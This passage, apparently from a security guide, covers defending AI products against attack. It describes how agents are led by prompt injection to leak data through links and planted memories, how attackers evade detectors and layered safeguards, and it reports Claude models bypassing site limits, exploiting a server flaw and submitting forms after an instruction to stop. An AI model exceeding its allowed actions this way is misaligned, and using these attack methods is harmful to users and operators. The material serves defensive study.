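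CAMP, Google's check on downloads, had a similar design. Users could keep a file that it judged malicious only through a small arrow, which Abu Rajab and colleagues say they deliberately made inconspicuous. CAMP needed this override because it raised many false alarms. For files without enough history, it showed a different message, saying that people did not commonly download them. Using two messages fits Egelman and colleagues' advice that a serious warning should not look like a mild one. Such steering can work well for downloads. Akhawe and Felt cite a Microsoft employee's statement that fewer than 5% of users clicked through Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads.

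### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week field experiment in which users heeded permission warnings substantially less as the weeks went by. The drop was much smaller for users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The team also tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over a working week. Attention recovered somewhat from one day to the next, but not enough to make up for the week's decline, according to the researchers' account in Boing Boing, *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). Four variations of the same warning were enough to sustain attention.

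The redesigned SSL warning, by contrast, lost almost none of its effect over four months, probably because it was rare. Google's statistics suggested that most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month. Akhawe and Felt's figures also suggest that frequency matters. The unrecognised-issuer fault caused 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through those warnings both more often and faster than warnings for rarer faults. They may have seen them repeatedly on sites they had good reason to trust, so this is weaker evidence than the field experiment.

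Changing a warning's appearance can make fake warnings harder to notice, because users may come to expect every warning to look different. Showing fewer warnings avoids this problem. A product can do this by remembering users' decisions, as Firefox did, provided it applies them narrowly. For example, a user's permission for an agent to contact one website should not allow the agent to run the same network command with any address.

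### Approval requests from AI agents

An agent's approval request is easier to click through than a browser warning. A browser warning is meant to stop users, whereas an agent asks permission to continue with something they asked for, so the expected answer is yes. And while a user might see an SSL warning once a month, a coding agent that asks before every command could easily ask dozens of times a day.

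The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It also warns that requests that users ignore or passively click through may create "the illusion of oversight". The problem grows when several agents work in parallel and exchange results, because nobody can review each output separately.

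Some proposals would require approval far too often. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a planted message made the assistant search a user's mail and leak what it found. To prevent this, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends, among other measures, human approval whenever an agent accesses sensitive data. A mail assistant accesses such data in almost every task, so its users would soon approve without looking. A narrower rule can use what the Frontier Model Forum calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent that has read private mail and a stranger's message would then ask for approval only before contacting someone new.

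Automatic checks can replace many of the remaining requests. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, lets an agent run tests or edit a copy of a file without asking. The Frontier Model Forum describes a link check that keeps agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker who hides stolen data in an address has to create a new one. The coding agent Claude Code combines permission rules, a model that assesses actions, and an optional sandbox.

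Each replacement can fail too. The attack on Claude Code through the ping command worked because Claude Code's developers had mistakenly exempted that command from approval. People also turn requests off. The attack on the code editor Cursor through a malicious support ticket worked only if the developer using it had disabled approval for the ticketing tool or turned on a mode that runs most actions without asking. An approval request might have stopped that attack, but only if the developer had left requests on and still read them.

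### An example with fifty requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day, of which 1 in 2,000 is harmful, and the user reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread. The agent makes a harmful request every 40 days on average, and the user approves nine out of ten of these, or about one every 44 days.

Now suppose that rules settle 45 of the 50 requests and the user reads four in five of the rest. If the harmful request is always among those shown, the user approves one in five harmful requests, or one every 200 days. The user also reads four requests a day instead of five. All the figures are assumptions. An increase in the reading rate from one in ten to four in five seems plausible given what is known about habituation, but it accounts for the whole improvement in the interval. If the user read only one in ten of the five requests, they would still approve a harmful one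 every 44 days.

The rules also have to pick the right five requests. If a share r of the harmful requests reaches the user and the rules approve the others, the number of harmful approvals per day is

0.025 × (1 − 0.8r)

| Set-up | Requests shown per day | Share the user reads | Days between harmful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gets every request | 50 | 10% | 44 |
| Rules show every harmful request | 5 | 80% | 200 |
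| Rules show half of the harmful requests | 5 | 80% | 67 |
| Rules pick five requests at random | 5 | 80% | 43 |

The approval rules do better than no rules only if they show the user more than one in eight harmful requests. That is easy to achieve, but showing all of them is much better than showing half, so most of the effort should go into deciding which requests the rules may approve without asking the user.

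The example also assumes that users recognise every harmful request they read. If they recognise only 70%, the best-case interval between harmful approvals drops from 200 days to 91. These figures are for one user. A firm with 100 such users would approve about two harmful requests a day without the rules and one every two days with them. Some harmful actions will therefore go through whatever the screen looks like, so the firm still needs limits on what an approved action can do.

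### When the request itself misleads

Reading more carefully doesn't help if the request hides what the agent is about to do. In the Copilot attack, the fooled assistant encoded the stolen data so that the user couldn't see it and put it into a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. The user chose to click, but even a careful reader couldn't have told from the screen what the click would do.

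The same trick works on an approval request if the model writes it. The request can read "May I send the project summary to your manager?" while the address in the actual command belongs to someone else. The product should write the request itself from the command it is about to run, and show the real recipient, amount or file. In a terminal, it should also strip out control codes. An attack called Terminal DiLLMa used a prompt injection to make a model print such codes, which the terminal then carried out. These codes can also move the cursor and overwrite text, so they could change a request after the product has displayed it.

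Accurate details aren't enough if they mean nothing to the user. In the forged invoice example, "Pay $5,000 to the account ending 2210?" is accurate, but few clerks know their supplier's account number. A better request would add that the last 14 payments to this supplier went to an account ending 8834, which would give the clerk a reason to call the supplier. The request should leave out the invoice, or at least not show it first. Several of Egelman and colleagues' participants ignored a warning because the page beside it looked trustworthy.

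The browser studies suggest some simpler precautions against accidental approval. The product should ignore keystrokes for a moment after the request appears, so that someone who is typing doesn't approve it by mistake. Closing the request or leaving it unanswered should count as a refusal. A second "Are you sure?" prompt is probably not worth adding unless it gives the user new information.

### Is the user a weak point or the only one who knows?

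*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats people as a weak link in any security design. Users may approve a malicious program because they don't understand the question, administrators may set rules too loosely, and developers may write faulty checks. The paper points out that if an agent needed consent to copy text from a web page into a terminal, the user would have to distinguish instructions from data, which security researchers themselves find hard.

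Xiang and colleagues argue that agents need the user because some requests are too ambiguous for even a perfect model to resolve. If someone asks for a summary of all urgent emails, "urgent" might mean a deadline within 24 hours or a particular label in the inbox. They consider this ambiguity a more fundamental reason to involve people than the risk of an action.

Both arguments are right, but about different questions. People are poor at spotting one bad request among 2,000, and the warning studies show how quickly they stop trying. However, only users know what they want. Security checks should therefore rely on rules and limits as far as possible, and questions to users should be about what they want. People also make mistakes when they write rules, as the exempted command in Claude Code shows. But a developer can test a rule before anyone relies on it, while nobody reviews a user's click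 on the thirtieth request of the day.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that an agent settle questions at the start of a task to avoid interruptions later. This also has a security benefit, because an agent that hasn't yet read any outside text can't be repeating an attacker's question. They compare the agent to a new assistant, who asks a lot at first and less after learning the employer's preferences. An agent that learns from past approvals needs some care, though, because approvals given without reading the requests don't show what the user prefers.

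Xiang and colleagues propose that an agent state each instruction it encounters during a task before following it, so that the system can trace where the instruction came from. The system could then block every instruction from outside or ask the user about each one. To ask less often, the agent could predict, before opening a source, whether it should contain instructions, as a software library's "get started" page should. The system would automatically reject instructions from sources that shouldn't contain any. An attacker would then do best to plant instructions where the agent expects them.

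Xiang and colleagues give an example that neither the agent nor the user can judge well. A developer asks an agent to look into a bug report, and the report says to download and run a script that reproduces the bug. Running the script is relevant to the task but may also give an attacker control of the computer. They say that such cases may need human judgement or a company policy, and note that developers run scripts like this themselves without checking them. The developer who gets the request "Run this script?" usually hasn't read the script and knows little about the person who posted it. By the rule for when to ask, a policy is the better choice here. The agent can run the script without asking, in a sandbox with no passwords or internet connection, and ask the developer only if the script needs more than that.

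## Choosing what the interface accepts and reveals

Besides showing users warnings and approval requests, an interface determines what strangers can send to a product, how often they can try, and what they learn from each answer. Restricting any of these makes an attack harder but usually makes the product somewhat worse for honest users.

### Forms instead of free text

A firm that takes invoices by email lets its suppliers write anything. With a web form, it can make them sign in, pick an open order from a list and enter an amount no higher than the order's total. A fraudster then has nowhere to enter new bank details and little room for a prompt injection. The form causes problems for honest suppliers when their case doesn't fit it, such as a delivery in two parts.

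A form stops protecting an AI agent once it includes a notes box that the agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting inputs that break explicit rules instead of trying to clean them up, but adds that valid inputs can still carry hostile instructions. Even a company name field can hold a short instruction, so the form can ask for a supplier number instead and take the name from the firm's own records.

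Someone also has to define what counts as valid, and Evtimov and colleagues found that many applications have no simple test for it. For example, a car should ignore a road sign printed on a poster, but large image collections give printed and real signs the same label. In speech, the standard collection for detecting fake recordings had only 18,000 utterances, compared with over 65,000 in a collection for transcription. The team also found that the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected.

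### Channels that are hard to fake

A product can gain some security by taking the picture itself, because it is harder to fool a physical camera than to upload altered pixels. A bank's app, for example, can open the phone's camera instead of accepting an image file. This shuts out customers whose camera is broken, and it fails against anyone who can feed the app a false camera signal.

A channel can also become easy to fake after a product comes to rely on it. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters obtained $77 million by using stolen photos and deepfakes that imitated a live person's responses. Raff and colleagues would have preferred people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing. That would require every honest user to visit an office, and some would lose the key.

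Physical attacks on video tend to produce flickering predictions, so a product can resist them by acting only when several frames in a row agree. Suppose a sticker fools a car's camera in 70% of frames, and the car acts only when ten consecutive frames agree. If the frames are independent, the sticker fools all ten frames in a given run with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the true probability is higher. Even with independent frames, the sticker has about a 35% chance of succeeding in at least one of the 15 separate ten-frame runs in five seconds of video. At 30 frames per second, the rule also delays the car by a third of a second, in which it travels 4.6 metres at 50 km/h.

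### Limiting the number of tries

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but only a 4.9% chance in five tries. This is the argument for a lockout, which blocks an account after a set number of failures.

Locking an account after repeated failures suits logins. If face recognition rejects the right person 3% of the time, someone who logs in 200 times a month will see about six failures, so a limit of five a month would lock out most such users. A limit of five in a row would almost never affect them. But a stranger can still lock someone out on purpose by failing five times on their account.

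Lockouts work less well for a content filter, because anyone can write a message that passes. A spammer testing drafts can send a harmless message after every fourth failure to reset the count. Attackers can also open more accounts. At five tries per account, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 20 accounts on average, which costs $200 if an account costs $10 and almost nothing if accounts are free.

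Raff and colleagues therefore recommend sign-up barriers, such as a credit card or an issued key, so that any attack takes at least some money or effort. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise suggests stronger identity or payment checks, because its defence against misuse must recognise the same person across sessions. Such checks exclude people without a card and those with good reasons to stay anonymous. They also fail against attackers with stolen cards or identities.

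### Detecting related queries

A product can also look at what an account sends. Someone who alters an image step by step until a model misjudges it has to submit thousands of nearly identical versions. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this pattern:

1. A neural network turns each submitted image into a list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists.
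2. The detector compares each new image with the account's earlier ones and averages the distance to the 50 closest.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

The attacker has to open a new account after each detection, so the number of detections is roughly the number of accounts needed to produce one successful image.

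| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates which changes help from many nearby versions | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Moves along the border between two answers | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimates as in the first row, but disguises each query | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Trains a rough copy of the model and attacks that | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector caught the first two attacks about once every 51 queries, almost as fast as possible given that it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. Disguising the queries raised the interval to about 138 queries. If the service remembers an account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could avoid detection by sending 10,000 unrelated images whenever a ban is near. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,500 per successful image at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the defence.

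At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm, the same as the attacker's chance in 100 tries. Some honest customers also send related images all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Closing an account at the first alarm would therefore be too harsh for most services.

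The detector misses attacks that someone prepares offline on a similar model. It also doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake. Chen and colleagues' model was right 92% of the time, so such an attacker needs about 13 ordinary images on average to find one.

Bans also leak information, because an attacker whose account is closed learns that the last images were too similar. Chen and colleagues thought that exploiting this would probably take thousands of fake accounts, and suggested delaying each ban to make it harder. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that use bans and rejections to learn how different two queries must be, then keep later queries just far enough apart. This raised success rates from almost 0% against the best defence to almost 100% against all four defences tested, including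 Chen and colleagues'.

Another of the four, *Blacklight* (2020), compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rejects similar queries instead of banning anyone, since a match may come from two unconnected customers who checked the same popular picture. But an attacker learns from a rejection immediately, whereas a service can delay a ban.

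### When the tries come from thousands of accounts

Attackers who want to copy a language model can ask many varied questions, rather than similar ones, and train a smaller model on the answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of such copying through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account can look like an ordinary user, and monitors that checked accounts one by one caught essentially none of Khilar's simulated campaigns.

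Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. On 17 weeks of real chat traffic not used in its design, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When attackers padded their questions with ordinary ones, the best version still caught 50% to 96%. A small model trained on answers from campaigns that escaped every detector improved at most 42% as much as one trained on answers from a detectable campaign.

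These tests were easier than real monitoring, because the attackers held 14% to 50% of the accounts under watch. Fifty attacking accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or below. Detection is limited because honest users also act in groups, such as a class working on the same homework. A campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than the most unusual honest group that week. For example, customers running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off one version of the monitor about as often as the copying did.

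Query monitoring works better when combined with the payment and network records that link accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of them, but it used thresholds and a campaign size that a real company wouldn't know. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) applies monitoring across accounts to hackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces and give each piece to an agent on a different account.

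### What an answer gives away

An attacker can use a confidence score to see whether a change helped even when the attack failed. Suppose a spammer has 20 possible wording changes, of which five together would get a message past a filter. If the filter returns its score, the spammer can try each change alone and find the five in 21 queries. If it returns only "blocked" or "delivered", each change tried alone comes back as "blocked".

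The spammer can still apply all 20 changes at once and, if that message gets through, undo them one by one, which also takes 21 queries. Hiding the score therefore helps most when the attacker has no message that already gets through. But honest customers may want the score so they can send borderline messages to a person. Giving "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number lets them do this and hides small improvements from the attacker.

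Refusal messages need a similar compromise. "We can't accept files over 10 MB" helps honest senders and gives an attacker little information, but "We blocked this message because of the second link" shows a phisher what to replace. A product can explain formatting errors in full, give only a general reason for security decisions, and let senders ask a person for review. Some honest senders will then have to wait without knowing what they did wrong.

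A face recognition service can likewise return "match" or "no match" instead of listing the closest faces with scores. Raff and colleagues suggest this for a company whose badly configured web service had left its training data and code open to anyone. The shorter answer is less useful to a guard who wants to see near misses. It also only slows attackers, since the attacks in Chen and colleagues' table used only the model's final answer.

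### How Proofpoint's scores leaked

Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into message headers, which most readers never see. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes collecting these scores and training a copycat model on them. An attacker with such a copy can test any number of draft emails offline, where lockouts and query detection don't apply. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the two researchers used what they learned to write malicious emails that got past the live system. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 (NVD, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*).

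Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company says that the copied engine detects only spam, and that the score was an interim one that the product doesn't use directly for blocking. It also says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers run a second engine that adapts to each recipient. Raff and colleagues agree that the risk was low, because nobody had attacked the other parts of the product. The arguments are reasonable, but Proofpoint has an interest in a low rating, and its response doesn't test the complete product against emails written using the copy.

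Proofpoint mainly recommends that customers' filters check that a recipient exists before accepting mail. Otherwise, a server further on could return the mail to an outside sender in a "bounce" message with the scores still in the header. Customers can also remove the header without making the filter less effective. Those who use the header in other software could instead remove it only from mail that leaves the firm.

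### Links and images that load by themselves

Chat products often load the images in a model's reply without a click. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app used this to send conversations out in an image's web address. The injected instructions were also saved in Memories, a feature that carries information about the user into later chats, so a single malicious page could leak every conversation from then on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* criticizes the product for letting outside text change a store it presumably trusted, and for letting the app contact any server whether or not the user's request required it. Information-flow labels could have marked the planted memory as untrusted.

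Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* recounts OpenAI's response. OpenAI received a report of the image leak in April 2023 and in December added a check on addresses, but only in the web version. Each app had to run the check itself, and the new Mac and Android apps launched without it. In May 2024 OpenAI closed a report about planted memories, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In September, after a demonstration of the full attack, it fixed the image leak in the Mac app, but web pages could still plant false memories.

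OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a later version of the check. ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses in a public index, built by a web crawler with no access to users' conversations. A list of trusted sites isn't enough, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them. When an address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the information that would be sent, so the user can judge it. Legitimate links that are private by design, such as an invitation to a shared document, also fail the check.

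The check reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. An attacker can publish many pages in advance and learn something from which ones the agent opens. A choice among 1,024 pages reveals ten bits, or about two letters. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests keeping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. It also warns that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about the check, much as the Mac app shipped without the earlier check.

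Other software can also load the link. Willison (2024) explains that Slack and Discord fetch any address posted in a chat to show a preview, so a tricked chatbot can leak data by posting a link, even if nobody clicks it. An app can switch off previews for its own messages in Slack, though its links then look plainer. In 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for users at higher risk. Willison (2026) reports that it limits outgoing requests but doesn't stop prompt injections from affecting the answers.

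### Secret or published?

Evtimov and colleagues explain that many security experts want companies to publish how their systems work. More people can then look for flaws, and designers have to build systems that stay secure when attackers know the details. Secrets tend to leak anyway, as Proofpoint's scores and the list inside Cylance's antivirus program did.

However, publishing a model helps attackers more than publishing ordinary code does, because they can use the parameters to compute gradients. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with perfect knowledge. Secrecy therefore helps, but an attacker who succeeds 33% of the time has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

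A company should rely more on secrets it can replace quickly. It can change a threshold in minutes, but replacing a model may take weeks. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining partly because attacks built on the old model then stop working. The best limits to publish are those that work even when everyone knows them, such as a spending cap or a check on link addresses. OpenAI has published the design of its link check. Some companies go further and release a model, as Google did with the file classifier that Gmail uses.

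A company that keeps its model secret can still let outside testers examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Evtimov and colleagues point out that even private reviewers struggle with a model, because they can't take it apart and test each piece as they would with ordinary software, and have to test its behavior instead.

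## Testing the layers together and repairing the product

A firm can test its model and each of its other defences to find their miss rates, but it mainly needs to know how often an attack gets past all of them. For two phishing models, multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer only if the second model does as well on the messages that the first missed as on the others. If it does, two models that each miss 10%, as in the earlier example, together miss 1%. But the messages that the first model misses are probably harder than average, so the combined miss rate is probably higher.

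Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both layers always miss the same attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two layers that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The second layer stops 90% of all attacks when tested alone, but only 45% of those that get past the first layer when the two layers' failures have a correlation of 0.5.

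### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ, a team runs every attack in a test set through both layers, including attacks the first layer blocks. Suppose each layer misses 40 out of 400 attacks, and 22 get past both. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, so ρ = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. Small test sets give imprecise estimates. With 100 attacks, two independent layers with these miss rates would have a 37% chance of showing no joint misses, and even with 400, the true joint rate in this example could be from about 3.5% to 8%.

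The team should report the joint miss rate as well as ρ, because ρ can look low when the layers have very different miss rates. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other 40%, ρ can't exceed 0.28, even if every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents' actions miss the same harmful actions. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. The checks were 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text and four language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, and a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected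 if their misses were independent.

Yang then measured the gain from adding one more layer to three judges. The table counts the harmful actions that the three judges missed and the new layer caught, summed over the four possible sets of three judges. Some layers ask for human review instead of deciding, so the table gives the count with and without those requests.

| Added layer | Missed when tested alone | Extra catches if a review request counts as a miss | Extra catches if it counts as a catch |
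|---|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| The same rules plus a set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The second column counts a review request as a miss. The cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added nothing when combined with the judges, which already caught the same actions. A firm choosing between two layers should therefore test each one together with the layers it already has. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on how review requests were counted. A firm whose staff approve most requests unread should count them mainly as misses.

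The judges may miss the same actions because they work alike, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. A judge from a third company overlapped with the others about as much, so changing suppliers does not reliably make the judges' mistakes independent. Adding a different kind of check, such as fixed rules, worked better in this test.

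### Attackers look for what the layers share

Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to beat the checks, and Yang warns against relying on the results where people are trying to. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection covering areas they weren't written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small, older language model and attacked them with knowledge of how each one worked. They argue that teams often confuse three questions:

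- Can an attacker who designs a separate attack for each layer reach the same goal past both?
- Does the same message get past both layers?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled product?

The formula for ρ answers only the second question. A message must read fluently to get past a filter for garbled text, for example, but fluency doesn't help it past a filter that checks meaning. An attacker could therefore beat each filter separately without having any single message that beats both. The layers also run in sequence, and some rewrite the message before the next one receives it, so results for separate layers don't predict the answer to the third question either.

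The assembled stack let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted in every comparison with enough data to tell, and it refused 83% of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60%. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set each adjustable filter to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. Many of the harmless test prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The gap between prediction and result is still a good reason to measure false alarms with every layer switched on.

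They also ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model as a control, which other teams should copy. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier than others. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Without this control, the team could have concluded that the safeguards shared a weakness when the overlap came largely from easy requests.

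An attacker can also work through the layers one at a time. Suppose three independent layers each let through one in ten variations of a message. An attacker who learns only whether the message arrived needs about 1,000 tries on average. If the product reveals which layer blocked the message, and changes that get it past one layer don't cause another to block it, the average falls to about 30. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a series of safeguards stage by stage. A product should therefore give the same reply whichever layer blocks a message.

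### How one model weakened Gmail's malware scanning

Layers can also fail together because one decides what the others examine. Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A quick scan looks for known malware, the next stage identifies the file type, and a scanner specialised in that type then examines the file closely. Running every specialised scanner on every file would be too slow. To identify file types, Google uses a model called Magika alongside simpler rules, and reports that Magika lets it send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners.

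In a separate study from their tests of prompt injection defences, Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika with Google's permission. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they made Magika misclassify its type in 90% of cases across seven common formats, without breaking the file. A malicious PDF could then be sent to the scanner for Windows programs. The attack was easier to prepare because Gmail ran the same model, with the same parameters, that Google had published.

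An invented example shows why this matters more than the quality of the scanners. Suppose the right scanner misses 2% of malware and the wrong one misses 90%. If an attacker fools the file-type model 90% of the time, the share of malware that gets through is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 90% = 81.2%

A perfect PDF scanner would lower the attack's overall success rate only to 81%. Cutting the success rate against the file-type model to 20% would lower the overall rate to 19.6%.

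The 90% figure is for Magika alone, and Gmail as a whole was harder to beat. Gmail blocks attachments whose names end in .exe, and it appears to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Nasr and colleagues got a malicious PDF delivered to a second account of their own, but the file they used to get around these rules won't open automatically on some computers. A single delivery doesn't show how often the full attack would work.

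They then tried several repairs, mostly against attackers who don't have Gmail's exact model but can train similar ones to practise on.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the published design but retrain the model privately | Success with 10 changed bytes fell from 90% to 35%, but rose again when attackers practised on several models |
| Hide which parts of the file the model reads | Attackers with enough practice models still succeeded more than 90% of the time |
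| Train the model on attacked files | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, or below 90% with stronger training, and larger changes still worked |
| Scramble the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them | Attackers with 512 practice models succeeded 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes |

Google deployed the last of these. It scrambles each file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more rounds, and trains the model on bytes scrambled the same way. An attacker can copy everything except the key, so the attacker's practice models learn from differently scrambled bytes, and a change that fools them seldom fools Gmail's model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Further rounds would make the bytes look nearly random and greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

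Nasr and colleagues acknowledge remaining gaps. Someone who obtains the key and the model can still attack it directly, and an attacker with a large budget can test files on the live system. Changing many bytes, even at random, also misleads the defended model fairly often, and malware authors have little reason to stop at 50 bytes. Even if each file has only a 20% chance of getting past the file-type model, an attacker who sends ten different files has an 89% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. Replacing a leaked key would also require training a new model.

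The extension rules suggest another repair outside the model. When Magika and the older file-type rules disagree, Gmail could send the file to the scanners for both types. This would take extra scanning time, but only for those files.

### Attacking the whole product

A test should start from the harm in the threat model. For the firm that pays invoices, the testers' goal is to get a forged invoice paid by any route. They should have the design documents, the rules and a working copy of the product with every layer turned on. The firm can withhold secrets that it can replace quickly, such as passwords and keys.

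The testers should also use more than one attack method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of safeguards, a guard model, which is a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests, cut the success rate of their first attack from 74% to 3%. When they switched to an attacking model that rewrites its own prompts, 19% of attacks got through with a thirtieth of the search budget. If the budget is a fair measure of effort, the first attack took nearly 200 times as much effort per success as the second. Another safeguard, which read the model's internal state, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well in an ordinary test but blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had worked on.

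These 2026 results fit what Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025, when adaptive attackers beat most of 12 published defences. The three-model vote on retrieved documents, which had seemed to cut attack success to 1%, failed in the same way. A score from a fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but it is poor evidence of how well the product will resist future attackers.

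Testers should report the cost per success. If a team spends 40 hours at $100 an hour and $500 on computing, and gets three forged invoices paid, the average cost is $1,500 per success, so an attacker would make money on a $5,000 invoice. If the same effort yields nothing after the firm repairs the product, the firm has learned only that this team needs more than $4,500 to succeed. A different team may know a cheaper way. Testers should also report the cost of the first success separately, because a method may be cheap to repeat once found, and the average doesn't show this.

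The same complete product should then process a few weeks of ordinary work, and people should check what it blocked, delayed or sent for review. For an agent, the main result is the share of tasks it finishes. The designs that limit what a fooled agent can do differed far more in task completion than in the attacks they stopped.

### Auditing what got through

Attack tests measure how the product handles attacks that the testers thought of. The firm can estimate how many real attacks the product misses by having experts examine a random sample of the items it let through.

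Suppose a mail filter handles a million messages a month and correctly blocks 9,000 attacks. Experts examine 3,000 of the roughly 990,000 other messages. If they find no attacks, the 3/n rule used earlier gives 95% confidence that attacks make up less than 0.1% of the delivered mail. The filter therefore missed at most about 990 of 9,990 attacks.

| Attacks found among 3,000 delivered messages | Upper limit on attacks delivered | Upper limit on the share of attacks missed |
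|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,570 | 15% |
| 3 | 2,560 | 22% |

The same audit is much less informative when attacks are rare. If the filter had blocked only 900 attacks, it could still have missed up to 52% of all attacks, even if the sample contained none. Reducing that limit to 10% would require reviewing about 30,000 messages. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work, so a firm with few attacks may have to rely more on attack tests and user reports.

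The sample has to be random. If experts choose suspicious-looking messages, they will find more attacks, but their results won't give an upper limit on the number of attacks in the messages they didn't review. Experts also miss some attacks, and if they recognise 80% of those they see, every upper limit on the number of delivered attacks rises by a quarter. Mixing known attacks into the sample, like the test questions for raters, measures the share they recognise.

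### Patching the guard before the model

After a failure, a firm can usually change a rule long before it can retrain the model. Anthropic's recent reports show both kinds of repair. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action that Anthropic's Claude models took on real websites, some of which belong to US federal, state and local agencies. Nobody had attacked the models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, and Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task.

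The table suggests a rule outside the model for each kind of case.

| What Claude did | A rule that could stop it | What the rule would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands and finish a calculation | Allow only the requests that the site's public page can produce | Blocks some legitimate uses of a site's programming interface |
| Submitted real forms, in one evaluation after an instruction to stop before the last step | Block every request that sends a form | The agent can practise form-filling only on copies of websites |
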